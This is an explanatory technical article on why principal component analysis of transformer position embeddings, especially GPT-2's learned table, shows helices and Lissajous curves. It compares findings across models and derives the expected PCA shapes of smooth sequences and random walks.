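# Helical structure in transformer positional embeddings and number representations

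## Position vectors, number vectors and how principal components draw them

Transformer language models, such as GPT-2, turn what they process into vectors, which are lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Some of these vectors represent items with a natural order, such as positions in a text or the integers. When researchers reduce such vectors to two or three dimensions for plotting, the points often trace a helix or a curve that oscillates back and forth.

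Interpretability researchers explain these shapes in two ways. One explanation is that training has found a convenient format for position or quantity, and the model computes with it. For example, one proposal is that models add numbers by rotating helices. The other explanation is that the shapes reflect little more than gradual change from one vector to the next. Nearly any list of vectors that changes gradually will produce waves and loops when plotted with the usual method, principal component analysis (PCA). Choosing between these explanations requires some knowledge of what the vectors are and what PCA does to them.

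### Where the vectors come from

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and can process up to 1,024 tokens of text at a time (Radford, Wu et al., 2019, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*). Each token in the vocabulary has its own learned vector, called an embedding, which contains 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 model and 1,600 in the largest.

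Each token's embedding is the starting value of its residual stream, a vector to which every layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as a running sum. Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer consists of several heads, each of which moves information from the residual stream of one token to that of another. A head computes a query vector for the receiving token and a key vector for each possible source, and the larger the inner product of query and key, the more that source contributes. An MLP layer is a small conventional neural network that transforms each token's vector separately.

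This description leaves out word order. The product of a query and a key depends only on the two vectors, not on the tokens' positions. Shuffling the input therefore shuffles the outputs in the same way and otherwise leaves them unchanged, as Li (2026) shows in *Position Encoding in Transformers*. GPT-2 does get some position information because its heads read only from the current token and earlier ones, and some transformers work without any explicit position signal. But GPT-2's designers gave it an explicit signal in the form of a table with 1,024 rows, one for each position, and, in the small model, 768 columns to match the embeddings. The model adds row 137 to the embedding of the token at position 137. In *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix*, Yedidia (2023) plotted the rows of this table and found that they form a helix.

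Training sets all 786,432 entries in GPT-2's position table. The design does not require neighbouring rows to be similar, which Li lists as a weakness of learned tables, so any regular shape in the table results from training. The original 2017 transformer instead computed its position vectors from sines and cosines at fixed frequencies, so a circle in those vectors follows from the design.

Most openly documented recent models have no position table to plot because they use rotary encoding, which acts inside the attention heads and leaves the embeddings unchanged. It splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. For a pair with rotation speed $\theta$, a query at position $m$ rotates by $m\theta$ and a key at position $n$ by $n\theta$. Their inner product then depends on position only through the difference $(n-m)\theta$,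 which is proportional to the distance between the tokens. The designers again choose the rotation speeds. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) describes an early large model that switched to rotary encoding, applying it to only the first quarter of the coordinates.

Li's survey of disclosed designs lists learned position tables for GPT-2 and GPT-3, and rotary encoding for the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. OpenAI has not disclosed what GPT-4 uses. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, describe a move among the newest models towards keeping rotary encoding in some layers and dropping position encoding from others. Kimi K3 has no explicit position encoding in its global attention layers, though *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (2026) gives evidence that such layers can still get relative position from the layers around them. The helix in GPT-2's table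 therefore appears in a type of position encoding that few language-model developers still choose.

Every language model has to represent numbers somehow. When the tokenizer gives each integer its own token, we can list the embeddings of 0, 1, 2 and so on in order, like the rows of a position table. We can also run the model on each number and record the residual stream at a later layer. The two lists of vectors may form different shapes, because the layers in between add to the vectors.

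### What PCA does

PCA finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The first principal component is the direction of greatest variance, the second is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. A three-dimensional plot shows each vector's coordinates along the first three components and omits the rest.

Let $X$ be a table with one row for each of $n$ items, after subtracting the average row. Its covariance matrix is $S = X^\top X/(n-1)$, and the variance along a unit vector $a$ is $a^\top S a$. Maximizing this variance gives $Sa = \lambda a$, so the components are the eigenvectors of $S$, and each eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the variance along its component. Dividing $\lambda$ by the sum of the eigenvalues gives the share of variance that the component explains. Course notes from SOCR, a statistics project at the University of Michigan,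 use the example of twins' heights with a correlation of 0.95. The eigenvalues are 1.95 and 0.05, so one number per pair, in effect the twins' average height, keeps 97.5% of the variance.

A list of five vectors with three coordinates each is enough to show the rest.

| Item | Vector | Inner product with items 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−2, −2, 2) | 12, 2, −4, −6, −4 | −2.83 | 2 |
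| 2 | (−1, −1, −1) | 2, 3, 2, −1, −6 | −1.41 | −1 |
| 3 | (0, 0, −2) | −4, 2, 4, 2, −4 | 0 | −2 |
| 4 | (1, 1, −1) | −6, −1, 2, 3, 2 | 1.41 | −1 |
| 5 | (2, 2, 2) | −4, −6, −4, 2, 12 | 2.83 | 2 |

The first two coordinates always move together, so PCA merges them into one direction, which explains 59% (20/34) of the variance. The third coordinate explains the other 41%. Plotted on these two components, the five points form a U.

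The middle column, read as a five-by-five table, is the similarity matrix $XX^\top$. These inner products are enough to draw the same U without the vectors themselves. If $X^\top X a = \mu a$, then multiplying both sides by $X$ gives $XX^\top(Xa) = \mu(Xa)$, where $Xa$ lists the items' coordinates along the component $a$. PCA does not determine the sign of each component, so an axis can be reversed, and a helix that winds to the left in one plot may wind to the right in another.

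PCA also doesn't use the order of the items. Shuffling the five rows rearranges the entries of the similarity matrix but doesn't change the components or move the dots. The person making the plot adds the order by joining the dots in sequence or colouring them by position, as Yedidia did with a scale from dark blue to dark red. An orderly path therefore reflects something real about which vectors resemble each other, though it may be only that neighbours are alike.

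When reading such plots, it helps to check how much of the variance the plotted components explain and which vectors went into the analysis. Wennberg and Henter (2024), in *Learned Transformer Position Embeddings Have a Low-Dimensional Structure*, ran PCA on the position tables of BERT and ALBERT, two families of text models from around the time of GPT-2. In one ALBERT model, ten components explain practically all the variance of the position vectors but only 21% of the variance of the word vectors. In one of the BERT models, the first three components of the position table explain just 25% of the variance, so a three-dimensional plot omits most of what distinguishes one position from another. The choice of vectors matters because PCA on the first hundred positions finds different axes from PCA on all of them, so a plot of all positions does not simply extend a plot of the first hundred.

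### Helices and curves that resemble them

A helix combines a steady advance with a rotation. In its simplest form the item with number $t$ sits at

$$(t,\ \cos \omega t,\ \sin \omega t),$$

with the three coordinates scaled as needed. The frequency $\omega$ is the angle turned per item, and the period $T = 2\pi/\omega$ is the number of items in one full turn. With a period of 10, the integers 3, 13 and 23 have the same angle and differ only in how far along the helix they lie. Without the advancing coordinate the curve is a circle, and those three integers coincide.

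A helix is one-dimensional, because one number fixes a point on it, but it needs three dimensions to contain it. In SOCR's notes, 500 slightly noisy points lie along a helix in ten-dimensional space, and an estimate based on counting neighbours puts its dimension at 1.12. PCA needs three components for the same curve because it finds only flat subspaces. Those components may not match the helix's three coordinates, since $t$ and $\sin \omega t$ are usually correlated over a limited range, and PCA then mixes them. Fitting the helix formula directly is therefore a better test than inspecting the axes.

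In a Lissajous curve every coordinate is a sinusoid, usually with its own frequency. For example, the pair $(\cos t, \cos 2t)$ traces a parabola, since $\cos 2t = 2\cos^2 t - 1$, much like the U of the five items above. With $\cos 3t$ as a third coordinate, the curve can be mistaken for a helix, because a plot of $\cos 2t$ against $\cos 3t$ crosses itself and closes a loop as $t$ runs from 0 to $\pi$. Plotting each coordinate separately against the item number distinguishes the two. A helix gives one straight line and two waves of equal frequency, a quarter-cycle apart, whereas the coordinates of a Lissajous curve are all waves, with different frequencies.

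A rippled curve is a single path that bends repeatedly through several dimensions as the value it encodes increases. A helix is a very regular rippled curve, but a rippled curve need not repeat at any fixed period.

The quantity that connects all these shapes to smoothness is autocorrelation, the similarity of two items as a function of the distance between them. For vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$, with the average subtracted, one takes the mean inner product of all pairs that are $d$ places apart:

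$$C(d) = \frac{1}{n-d}\sum_{i=1}^{n-d} v_i \cdot v_{i+d}.$$

For the five vectors in the table, $C(d)$ is 6.8, 2, −3, −6 and −4 for $d$ from 0 to 4. A list is smooth when $C$ stays high at short distances, but however smooth it is, it need not be periodic. For points on a circle, $C(d)$ is proportional to $\cos \omega d$, so it returns to its maximum every $T$ items.

In some models, the autocorrelation $C$ determines nearly the entire similarity matrix. Wennberg and Henter found that in an ALBERT position table, each row of this matrix is roughly the row above it shifted by one place, so the similarity of two positions depends on little besides their distance. Because the matrix determines the PCA plot, the plot's shape then depends almost entirely on how similarity falls off with distance.

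### Three things "a helix" can mean

A researcher who writes that a model represents numbers as a helix may be making a purely geometric claim, that the vectors lie near a helical curve. This can be tested with plots, shares of variance and, above all, the error of a fitted formula, preferably on items left out of the fit. Wennberg and Henter make only geometric claims. They report that the leading components come in pairs that behave like a sine and a cosine, and they state that they did not analyse how this structure affects attention.

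The claim that the curve reflects more than smoothness is stronger, and the model's own plot cannot establish it. Testing it requires either a mathematical account of what PCA does to smooth lists in general or surrogate data, meaning artificial vectors with the same smoothness and no helix built in. Neuroscientists have the same problem with recordings of brain activity. In *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, a commentary on work by Shinn, Dyer and Kording (2023) explain that PCA extracts oscillating components from signals merely because they change slowly over time or space. They conclude that any result of this kind is "compatible with a large family of potential realities". If a helix fits well, the vectors do lie on the curve, but it is still unclear whether the curve needs any explanation beyond smoothness.

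A third possible claim is that later layers use the curve, so that changing it would change the model's answers. Neither of the other claims implies this one. A helix could outperform every smoothness control and still be unused, while an attention head could rely on a curve shaped by smoothness alone to find the previous token. Recovering the number or position with a linear probe, a simple classifier or regression trained on the internal vectors, doesn't establish use either, since the probe may pick up information that the model never uses.

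Evidence that a model uses a representation has to come from interventions. Enouen and Galhotra give an example unrelated to helices. Their prompts assign objects to boxes and ask which box holds a given object. They use activation patching, which copies an internal vector from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another. They choose the prompts so that each hypothesis about the vector's content predicts a different answer. The model should name box B if the vector carries the answer's place in the list, box C if it carries the object's name, and box A if it points directly to the answer. If the patch has no effect, the model should still name box D. Across 29 similar tasks, place in the list accounted for 65% of the answers that fit one of the three hypotheses in a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, and for 22% in a small Gemma model.

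The same logic applies to a helix. Researchers can replace a number's vector with the nearest point on the fitted curve and check whether the model can still do arithmetic. They can also move the vector along the curve to another number's position and check whether the answer changes to match. The control is an equally large change in an unrelated direction.

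## Helices in the learned position embeddings of GPT-2 and similar models

The helix that Yedidia found in GPT-2's position table takes up very few of the 768 dimensions. In the smallest model, the first three principal components explain about 90% of the variance. As Yedidia remarks, a human designer might have left 767 dimensions free for meaning and used a single coordinate that counts from 0 to 1,023, which would have produced a straight line.

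People had noticed parts of this pattern earlier. A Reddit user pointed out that many columns of the table look roughly like sine waves when plotted against position. Lukas Finnveden found that the cosine similarity between rows (their inner product divided by the product of their lengths) rises and falls periodically. A helix explains both observations, because each column combines a linear trend with two waves, and rows one full turn apart point in similar directions.

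### Nine versions of GPT-2

Yedidia repeated the plot for the nine GPT-2 models in TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability research. OpenAI trained four, and Stanford researchers trained the other five on OpenWebText, a public imitation of OpenAI's unreleased dataset. Eight of the nine show a clear helix, while the curve for GPT-2 XL, the largest, is only faintly helical. The Stanford helices have more loops and look shakier, and three components explain less of their variance. Yedidia does not know why. Since the architecture is the same, the number of loops must depend on the data or on details of the training.

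The helix's shape also depends on which positions are included in the PCA. In OpenAI's models, the early end of the helix looks frayed. When Yedidia dropped the first 100 positions and reran the PCA, the fraying disappeared and the three components explained substantially more of the variance. The Stanford models hardly changed. PCA on the first 100 positions alone showed that OpenAI's models space the first few positions widely apart. In those models, the clean helix therefore describes the embeddings from about position 100 onwards.

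Two positions lie well off the curve. Yedidia left position 0 out of every plot because it is always an outlier, and found that the last position, 1,023, is one too. Wennberg and Henter found that the first and last positions are also outliers in an ALBERT model with 512 positions. They explain that ALBERT's training texts always have one particular special token in the first position and another in the last. The model receives only the sum of a token vector and a position vector, so adding any vector to the first position's embedding and subtracting it from the special token's embedding would leave the model's input unchanged. Training therefore does not favor any one way of splitting the sum. This explanation applies to GPT-2's position 0 only if nearly every training text began with the same marker token.

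Position 1,023 needs a different explanation, because ordinary words appear there. No later token attends to it. If training also scores only predictions whose answer falls inside the same 1,024-token window, the prediction at the last position is not scored, and its embedding receives no gradient. *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model*, which describes a similar helix in a much smaller network, shows position 1,023 almost exactly at the centre of the plot. An embedding that training had never moved from a small random starting value would lie roughly there.

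### BERT, ALBERT and other learned tables

BERT and ALBERT each learn 512 position embeddings. Wennberg and Henter measured how concentrated the variance of these embeddings is in twelve versions of the models, and compared the results with those for the original transformer's fixed sines and cosines. The table shows four of the twelve versions.

| Model | Position vectors, first 3 components | Position vectors, first 10 components | Word vectors, first 10 components |
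|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT base v2 | 44% | 100% | 21% |
| ALBERT xxlarge v2 | 29% | 72% | 18% |
| BERT base cased | 28% | 64% | 10% |
| BERT large uncased | 23% | 53% | 10% |
| Fixed sines and cosines | 28% | 52% | n/a |

Half the variance of the position vectors lies in 1.4% to 5.5% of the components, compared with 19% to 30% for word vectors. Wennberg and Henter conclude that position typically takes up under 10% of the available dimensions. Three components explain 90% of the variance in GPT-2 small, but much less in all of these models. This share does not measure how circular the vectors are. The fixed encoding in the bottom row consists entirely of circles, yet three components explain only 28% of its variance because it has many circles of equal size.

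The first ten components of the ALBERT tables, plotted against position, are smooth waves that come in pairs of similar frequency. In ALBERT base v2, the strongest waves complete 1, 5, 15 and 49 turns over the 512 positions. The first two components together trace almost one full circle, which is enough to give almost every position its own angle. Pairs of equal frequency suggest real circles rather than a Lissajous curve. The shape combines several circles, but it is not strictly a helix because no coordinate advances steadily.

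Wennberg and Henter note that ten components is close to nine, the number of binary digits needed to label 512 positions, and suggest that each wave may act a little like a digit. The larger models are evidence against this. BERT large also has 512 positions, but ten components explain barely half of the variance in its position embeddings.

Other learned tables are less regular. *Giving LLMs too much RoPE* (Luo and Love, 2025) plots cosine similarity against distance for several model families. Similarity oscillates strongly in all sizes of GPT-2, including XL, so XL's table is periodic even though its three-dimensional plot is not a clean helix. It also oscillates in the smaller Galactica models, which were trained on academic papers, but in the 6.7-billion-parameter version it tends towards a decline without oscillation. In the OPT family, the 350-million-parameter model resembles GPT-2,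 while the 125-million-parameter model and all the larger ones lack the periodic pattern. CodeParrot, which has GPT-2's architecture but was trained on Python code, has a different oscillation from GPT-2, and the pattern also differs between its 110-million- and 1.5-billion-parameter versions.

Luo and Love also examined GPT-2 small models trained on neuroscience articles. Similarity fell weakly up to a distance of about 450 tokens, then dipped below zero and returned to zero. This happened whether the training text ran forwards, backwards or in permuted order.

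Halvdansson (2025), in *What do learned positional embeddings look like?*, trained an 89-million-parameter model with 256 positions on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Neighbouring positions again had similar embeddings, and averaging over all 512 coordinates showed clear autocorrelation. Individual coordinates were noisy, though, and much rougher than the sinusoids of a fixed encoding. Training thus seems to make neighbouring positions similar fairly reliably, while whether the oscillation appears seems to depend on model size and data. Luo and Love ask whether the oscillations are useful or an artifact of training.

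### Position curves deeper in the network

The table only shows what enters the first layer. To follow position further up, Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, ran many texts through each model and split the residual stream at position $t$ of text $c$ into four parts:

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \text{pos}_t + \text{ctx}_c + \text{resid}_{c,t}.$$

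Here $\mu$ is the overall average. The vector $\text{pos}_t$ is the average over all texts at position $t$, minus $\mu$, and $\text{ctx}_c$ is the average over all positions of text $c$, minus $\mu$. The last term is the remainder. Song and Zhong call the vectors $\text{pos}_t$ the positional basis. Averaging over texts cancels most of what depends on the words, so these vectors isolate position even in the middle of the network. In GPT-2 and several other models, they form a continuous, curving path in a few dimensions, nearly at right angles to the vectors $\text{ctx}_c$. In the last few layers, the path may collapse into even fewer dimensions.

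The same curve appears in every layer of GPT-2, and the layers must be adding position information of their own rather than only carrying the input table up through the residual stream. Song and Zhong found that the average length of the model's vectors grows more than a hundredfold through the network, and that the vectors at layer 0 and layer 1 are almost perpendicular.

*Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) gives a better idea of how many dimensions the curve needs. They averaged GPT-2's residual stream over 128 book excerpts and over the middle layers, scaled the resulting vectors to equal length, and kept six components instead of the usual three. (They call the model GPT-2 Large but describe twelve blocks, which matches GPT-2 small.) All fifteen pairs of components show a clear pattern across positions. A simple helix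 would fill only three components, or four, since they did not subtract the average vector first, and the rest would be noise. Several circles with different periods, or a Lissajous curve, would fill all six. The same procedure on LLaMA, which uses rotary encoding, gave a long tail of early positions leading into a dense cloud.

Helices can also appear when the input table is fixed. Lu and Guo (2023), in *The Double Helix inside the NLP Transformer*, trained a small Portuguese-to-English translation model with 128-dimensional vectors and the original sine and cosine encoding. PCA on the first 80 rows of that encoding gives an arch, with the variance spread over many components. The output of the encoder, which reads the Portuguese, forms a helix in three dominant components when averaged over 1,000 sentences. Lu and Guo found another helix in the second layer of the decoder, which writes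 the English, and suggest that the shape is fundamental to transformers. One small model is weak evidence for that, especially since the decoder's final output forms an arch again. *Fractional neural attention for efficient multiscale sequence processing* (2025) compared three models on one sentence and found that ALBERT's vectors formed a circle and GPT-2's a spiral, but BERT's fell into clusters.

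A smooth curve in a plot of hidden states may also arise without any training, a problem that plots of the position embedding table don't have. According to *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, nearby positions can have more similar vectors than distant ones in networks with no position encoding, even when the weights are still random. This is probably because neighboring tokens, such as tokens 500 and 501, average over almost the same set of earlier tokens.

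### Would a helix help a model to look back?

The most popular explanation comes from a commenter on Yedidia's post. Many patterns in text, such as common phrases, depend on the distance between words and hardly at all on their position in the document. An attention head could use these patterns if it could look back $N$ tokens from any position. If positions lie on a circle, a single rotation maps each position to the one $N$ tokens earlier.

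Let position $n$ sit at $p_n = (\cos \omega n, \sin \omega n)$, and let $R_N$ be the rotation by the angle $N\omega$, which carries $p_n$ to $p_{n+N}$. A head whose weights apply this rotation to the keys computes

$$p_m \cdot R_N\, p_n = \cos \omega(m - n - N)$$

for a query at position $m$. The score is highest at $n = m - N$, whatever $m$ is. The head needs only one set of weights for the entire text, and another head can use a different $N$.

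The weakness of this scheme is precision. On a circle of radius 1, the correct token's score exceeds its neighbour's by about 0.00008 if the circle turns once in 512 positions, and by about 0.18 if it turns 49 times. Wennberg and Henter measured both frequencies in ALBERT. But the fast circle repeats every ten positions or so, so a head would also need a slow one to tell the turns apart. A slow helix alone could direct attention to a broad region some way back, but picking out one token would take enormous weights. The look-back argument is therefore a better reason for several circles of different speeds than for the one helix visible in a three-dimensional plot.

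Another commenter in the discussion asked why a straight line would not work just as well, since moving $N$ places along a line is also a fixed shift. A reply called a line "just a helix that doesn't curve" and argued that ending up with exactly a line would be a great coincidence. Lu and Guo reach a similar result by requiring the inner product of two position vectors to stay the same when both positions move by the same amount. The general solution is a combination of circles. They count the helix and the straight line as limiting cases; an arc of a very large circle, for example, is nearly straight.

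As geometry this is right, but attention compares vectors by inner products, and there a straight line fails. If $p_n = a + nb$, then any choice of query and key weights gives a score of the form

$$\alpha + \beta m + \gamma n + \delta mn.$$

If position embeddings lay on a straight line, a head's positional score for a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$ would rise steadily with $n$, fall steadily, or stay flat. The head could favour the earliest token or the latest one, but never the one $N$ places back. A parabola is enough to fix this. If each position has the coordinates $n$ and $n^2$, a head can compute $2(m-N)n - n^2$, which peaks at $n = m - N$ for every $m$. Looking back a fixed distance therefore requires the path to curve, but the curve need not be a helix, since a parabola has no turns and no period. The parabola is not compact, however, because $n^2$ passes a million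 before the end of GPT-2's window.

### Would limits on length make a line curl up?

Large vectors are a problem in GPT-2 because layer normalization rescales the residual stream to a standard length before each attention and MLP layer, so doubling a vector has no effect. If all positions lay on a line running outwards from the origin, normalization would erase the differences between them. Commenters on Yedidia's post used this to explain the helix. They argued that a line must be long to keep 1,024 positions a useful distance apart, and that if the vectors must stay within a bounded region, the line has to curl into a circle for short texts and a helix for longer ones.

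Curling increases the spacing between neighbouring position vectors when their length is limited. If every vector must lie within a distance $R$ of the origin, 1,024 points spread evenly along a straight line through that region are about $0.002R$ apart. One turn around the edge increases the spacing to about $0.006R$, and a flat coil of ten turns increases it to about $0.06R$.

The norms (lengths) of the position vectors fit this reasonably well. In *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, Gibson (2025) found that they vary only moderately after the first 100 positions in GPT-2 small, medium and large. The norms in the two-layer model also fall at first and then level off.

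Gibson has a further reason why a model would benefit from constant norms. Write $W_E[t]$ for the embedding of token $t$ and $W_{pos}[i]$ for row $i$ of the position table. Leaving aside some constants, normalization divides their sum by its length. As the two kinds of vector are almost perpendicular (the highest cosine similarity Gibson found is 0.15), that length is roughly

$$\sqrt{|W_E[t]|^2 + |W_{pos}[i]|^2}.$$

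The strength at which a word reaches the first attention layer depends on the norm of $W_{pos}[i]$. If that norm equals a constant $C$, the position drops out of the formula and the word has the same strength everywhere. This is a plausible benefit, but Gibson did not test whether it explains why the norms came out that way.

Constant norms also limit the shape. The ends of a regular helix centred on the origin are farther from the origin than its middle, but points of equal norm lie on a sphere. The coil therefore has to narrow towards its ends unless other coordinates compensate. One of Yedidia's readers noticed that the radius does vary in some of the nine plots.

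The bounded-length argument doesn't explain the coil by itself, because GPT-2 has enough dimensions to spread its positions out without one. In 768 dimensions, 1,024 vectors of equal length $R$ can all be nearly perpendicular, which puts each about $1.4R$ from every other, much farther than any coil allows. To get a coil, one must also assume that the model keeps dimensions free for other uses and that neighbouring positions should be similar. The narrow range of dimensions in the learned tables gives the first assumption some support. The second assumption makes the path smooth, and any long smooth path in a small region has to bend back on itself, but the limit on length doesn't make the bends regular.

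The two arguments work best together because the look-back argument gives a reason for regular bends. Even combined, they are hard to reconcile with Luo and Love's survey, which found that the tables of larger OPT models are not periodic, although those models need to look back as much as GPT-2 does. The neuroscience models raise a different difficulty. Permuting the training text breaks up the common phrases that are supposed to make looking back useful, yet similarity still declined with distance much as it did for text in normal order.

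### Questions that need more than a plot

Yedidia did not settle what causes the helix. Yedidia mentioned that a small network trained on modular addition had learned to use trigonometric functions, but said this could be a coincidence, because modular arithmetic has a much more obvious connection to periodic functions than word order does.

A long random walk in many dimensions has about 83% of its variance in its first three principal components, so the 90% figure for GPT-2 small is less striking than it seems. The number of loops isn't useful evidence either without an estimate of how many an ordinary smooth sequence would make.

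A plot also cannot show which part of the table the model uses. The heads that attend to the previous token might use the three large components, the smaller components that account for the remaining tenth of the variance, or information from outside the table.

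## Why smooth sequences produce waves and loops under principal component analysis

To judge GPT-2's helix, we need to know what PCA would produce from 1,024 vectors that change gradually but have no helix built in. This can be calculated fairly exactly, including the number of loops and the share of variance. The calculation starts from the similarity matrix $XX^\top$ and Wennberg and Henter's finding that, in ALBERT, the entries of this matrix depend almost entirely on the distance between positions.

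### Constant diagonals

Suppose the inner product of items $i$ and $j$ is $c(i-j)$, a function of their separation alone. Each diagonal of the matrix of inner products then repeats a single value, because all the pairs on it have the same separation. This is called a Toeplitz matrix. Multiplying a list of numbers by this matrix replaces each number with a weighted sum of the numbers around it, using the same weights everywhere. *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* (2020), a short blog post on loops in PCA plots, bases its explanation on this fact.

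The calculation is exact when the items form a closed ring, as the months of the year do. Take a wave that completes $k$ whole cycles around a ring of $n$ items, and write $\theta = 2\pi k/n$ for the angle it advances per item. The weighted sum at item $i$, taken once around the ring, is

$$\sum_d c(d)\cos\theta(i+d) = \cos\theta i \sum_d c(d)\cos\theta d \;-\; \sin\theta i \sum_d c(d)\sin\theta d.$$

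Similarity is the same in both directions, so $c(d) = c(-d)$ and the last sum cancels to zero. What remains is the original wave multiplied by a number,

$$\lambda(\theta) = \sum_d c(d)\cos\theta d.$$

The wave is therefore an eigenvector of the similarity matrix, so its values are the items' coordinates along a principal component. A sine wave of the same frequency has the same eigenvalue $\lambda$, so the components come in pairs, and each pair places the items around a circle. The discrete Fourier transform writes any list as a sum of these sine and cosine waves, so together they account for all the components.

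Principal component analysis can produce a circle even when each item is similar only to its immediate neighbours. Suppose twelve items on a ring each have similarity 1 to themselves, ½ to each of their two neighbours and 0 to everything else. The wave with $k$ cycles around the ring then has eigenvalue $\lambda = 1 + \cos(2\pi k/12)$. Subtracting the average vector removes the flat wave, $k = 0$. The largest remaining pair has $k = 1$ and explains 37% of the variance, and the pair with $k = 2$ explains 30%. A plot of the first two components is therefore a perfect circle of twelve points.

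Dordek et al. (2015), in *Extracting grid characteristics from spatially distributed place cell inputs using non-negative PCA*, found the two-dimensional version of this effect in a model of the brain's navigation system. They simulated an animal wandering through a space whose opposite edges join, with "place cells" that each respond near one location. PCA on the cells' activity gave periodic patterns across the space. The eigenvalues came in groups of four because each frequency has a sine and a cosine in each of two directions.

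Positions in a text form an open sequence rather than a ring, since position 0 is not a neighbour of position 1,023. Near the ends, part of the weighted sum is missing. If similarity fades over a distance much shorter than the sequence, the calculation still holds in the middle, and the components stay close to sinusoids. On a ring, sine and cosine waves of the same frequency have equal variance because shifting a wave doesn't change its variance. In an open sequence, shifting a wave changes how it meets the ends, so each permitted frequency has only one wave instead of a pair. The permitted frequencies are also about half a cycle apart over the length of the sequence, instead of a whole cycle.

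### A random walk in numbers

The simplest smooth sequence with no pattern in it is a random walk, in which each vector equals the previous one plus a random step. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) works out what PCA does to a random walk in a space of very many dimensions. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein wanted to understand plots of a network's weights during training, but the same algebra applies when the steps separate positions in a text.

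The constant-diagonal argument fits a random walk only loosely. With steps of length 1 from the origin, the inner product of points 1 and 2 is about 1, while that of points 100 and 101 is about 100. Distances, however, depend only on how far apart the points are in the sequence. Random steps in a space of many dimensions are almost perpendicular to one another, so by Pythagoras the squared distance between points $i$ and $j$ is $|i-j|$. These distances determine the principal components exactly.

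Let $v_i$ be the points after subtracting their average. Their inner products follow from the distances:

$$v_i\cdot v_j = \tfrac12\left(|v_i|^2 + |v_j|^2 - |i-j|\right).$$

Let $u$ list the points' coordinates along one component. These coordinates add up to zero, so multiplying $u$ by the matrix of inner products gives, at item $i$, a constant minus $\tfrac12\sum_j |i-j|\,u_j$. Since $u$ is an eigenvector, this must equal $\lambda u_i$. Now compare each item with its two neighbours. The constant drops out, and $|i-j|$ bends only at $j = i$, which leaves

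$$\lambda\,(u_{i+1} - 2u_i + u_{i-1}) = -u_i.$$

The curve $u$ bends back towards zero in proportion to its height, which is the equation of a vibrating string, and its solutions are sinusoids. The same comparison at the first item gives $\lambda(u_2 - u_1) = -u_1$, so the wave must start out flat, and likewise at the last item. The waves that satisfy both conditions are cosines with a whole number $k$ of half-cycles:

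$$u_t = \cos\frac{\pi k (t-\frac12)}{n}, \qquad \lambda_k = \frac{1}{2 - 2\cos(\pi k/n)} \approx \frac{n^2}{\pi^2k^2}.$$

Since $1 + \frac14 + \frac19 + \dots = \pi^2/6$, component $k$ explains a share $6/(\pi^2k^2)$ of the variance.

| Component | Cycles over the whole sequence | Share of variance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½ | 60.8% | 60.8% |
| 2 | 1 | 15.2% | 76.0% |
| 3 | 1½ | 6.8% | 82.7% |
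| 4 | 2 | 3.8% | 86.5% |
| 5 | 2½ | 2.4% | 89.0% |

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein derive the same shares of variance differently, by treating the sequence as a ring in the limit of many steps. This approximation is imprecise, because a ring would produce whole cycles, in pairs with equal shares. However, their simulation of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions supports the half-cycles. For the first five components, the predicted and simulated results mostly differed by less than the width of the plotted line.

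The ring describes a random walk that has to return to its starting point. The walk's first two principal components each complete one cycle and each explain about 30% of the variance, so PCA produces a circle.

When the ends of the sequence are left open, any two components trace a Lissajous curve. The first three trace the curve described earlier, which can be mistaken for a helix. The first coordinate moves steadily from one side to the other because it follows half a cycle of a cosine, while the other two go around the centre in a constant direction, making about one and a quarter turns. So one should expect a random walk to produce a plot with a single loop.

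Plotting later components produces more loops. The curve traced by components $k$ and $k+1$ goes around the centre about $(2k+1)/4$ times, or 2.25 times for the fourth and fifth. The sample code in *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* plots the first, fourth and fifth components of a 200-step random walk.

### How far the result applies to GPT-2's table

The clean formula assumes many more dimensions than steps. GPT-2 small has only 768 dimensions for 1,024 positions, but this makes little difference. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also ran 1,000 steps in 1,000 dimensions, with random steps that favoured some directions over others, and still got recognizable Lissajous curves. A LessWrong forum post, *the purposeful drunkard*, shows how the plot of the first two components changes as dimensions increase. In five dimensions, it still looks like aimless wandering. For 250 points in 25 dimensions,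 it already looks orderly, and in 500 dimensions the walk seems to follow a directed path. The effect depends on how many independent directions the steps take, so the theory would not cover a position table whose steps all lay within a handful of directions.

GPT-2 small's three-component share of 90% exceeds the random walk's 83%, but smoother random walks can also reach 90%, so the difference is not evidence of a helix. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein give a formula for random walks with momentum, in which each step keeps a fraction of the previous one. If that fraction is 0.9, the walk holds its direction for about ten steps, and the three-component share over 1,024 steps rises to about 85%. If it is 0.99, the walk holds its direction for about a hundred steps, and the share is roughly 95%. A steady drift in one direction would also raise the share, by adding variance to the first component.

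The share of variance explained by the first three components can also fall if each step includes a pull back towards the origin equal to a fraction $\alpha$ of the current distance. In this Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, the similarity of two points fades exponentially with their separation. With $\alpha = 0.01$, it fades over about 100 steps, and three components explain a little under half the variance of 1,024 points. The share therefore mainly measures how far smoothness extends relative to the length of the sequence, so neither GPT-2 small's high figure nor the lower ones for BERT and ALBERT are evidence for or against a helix.

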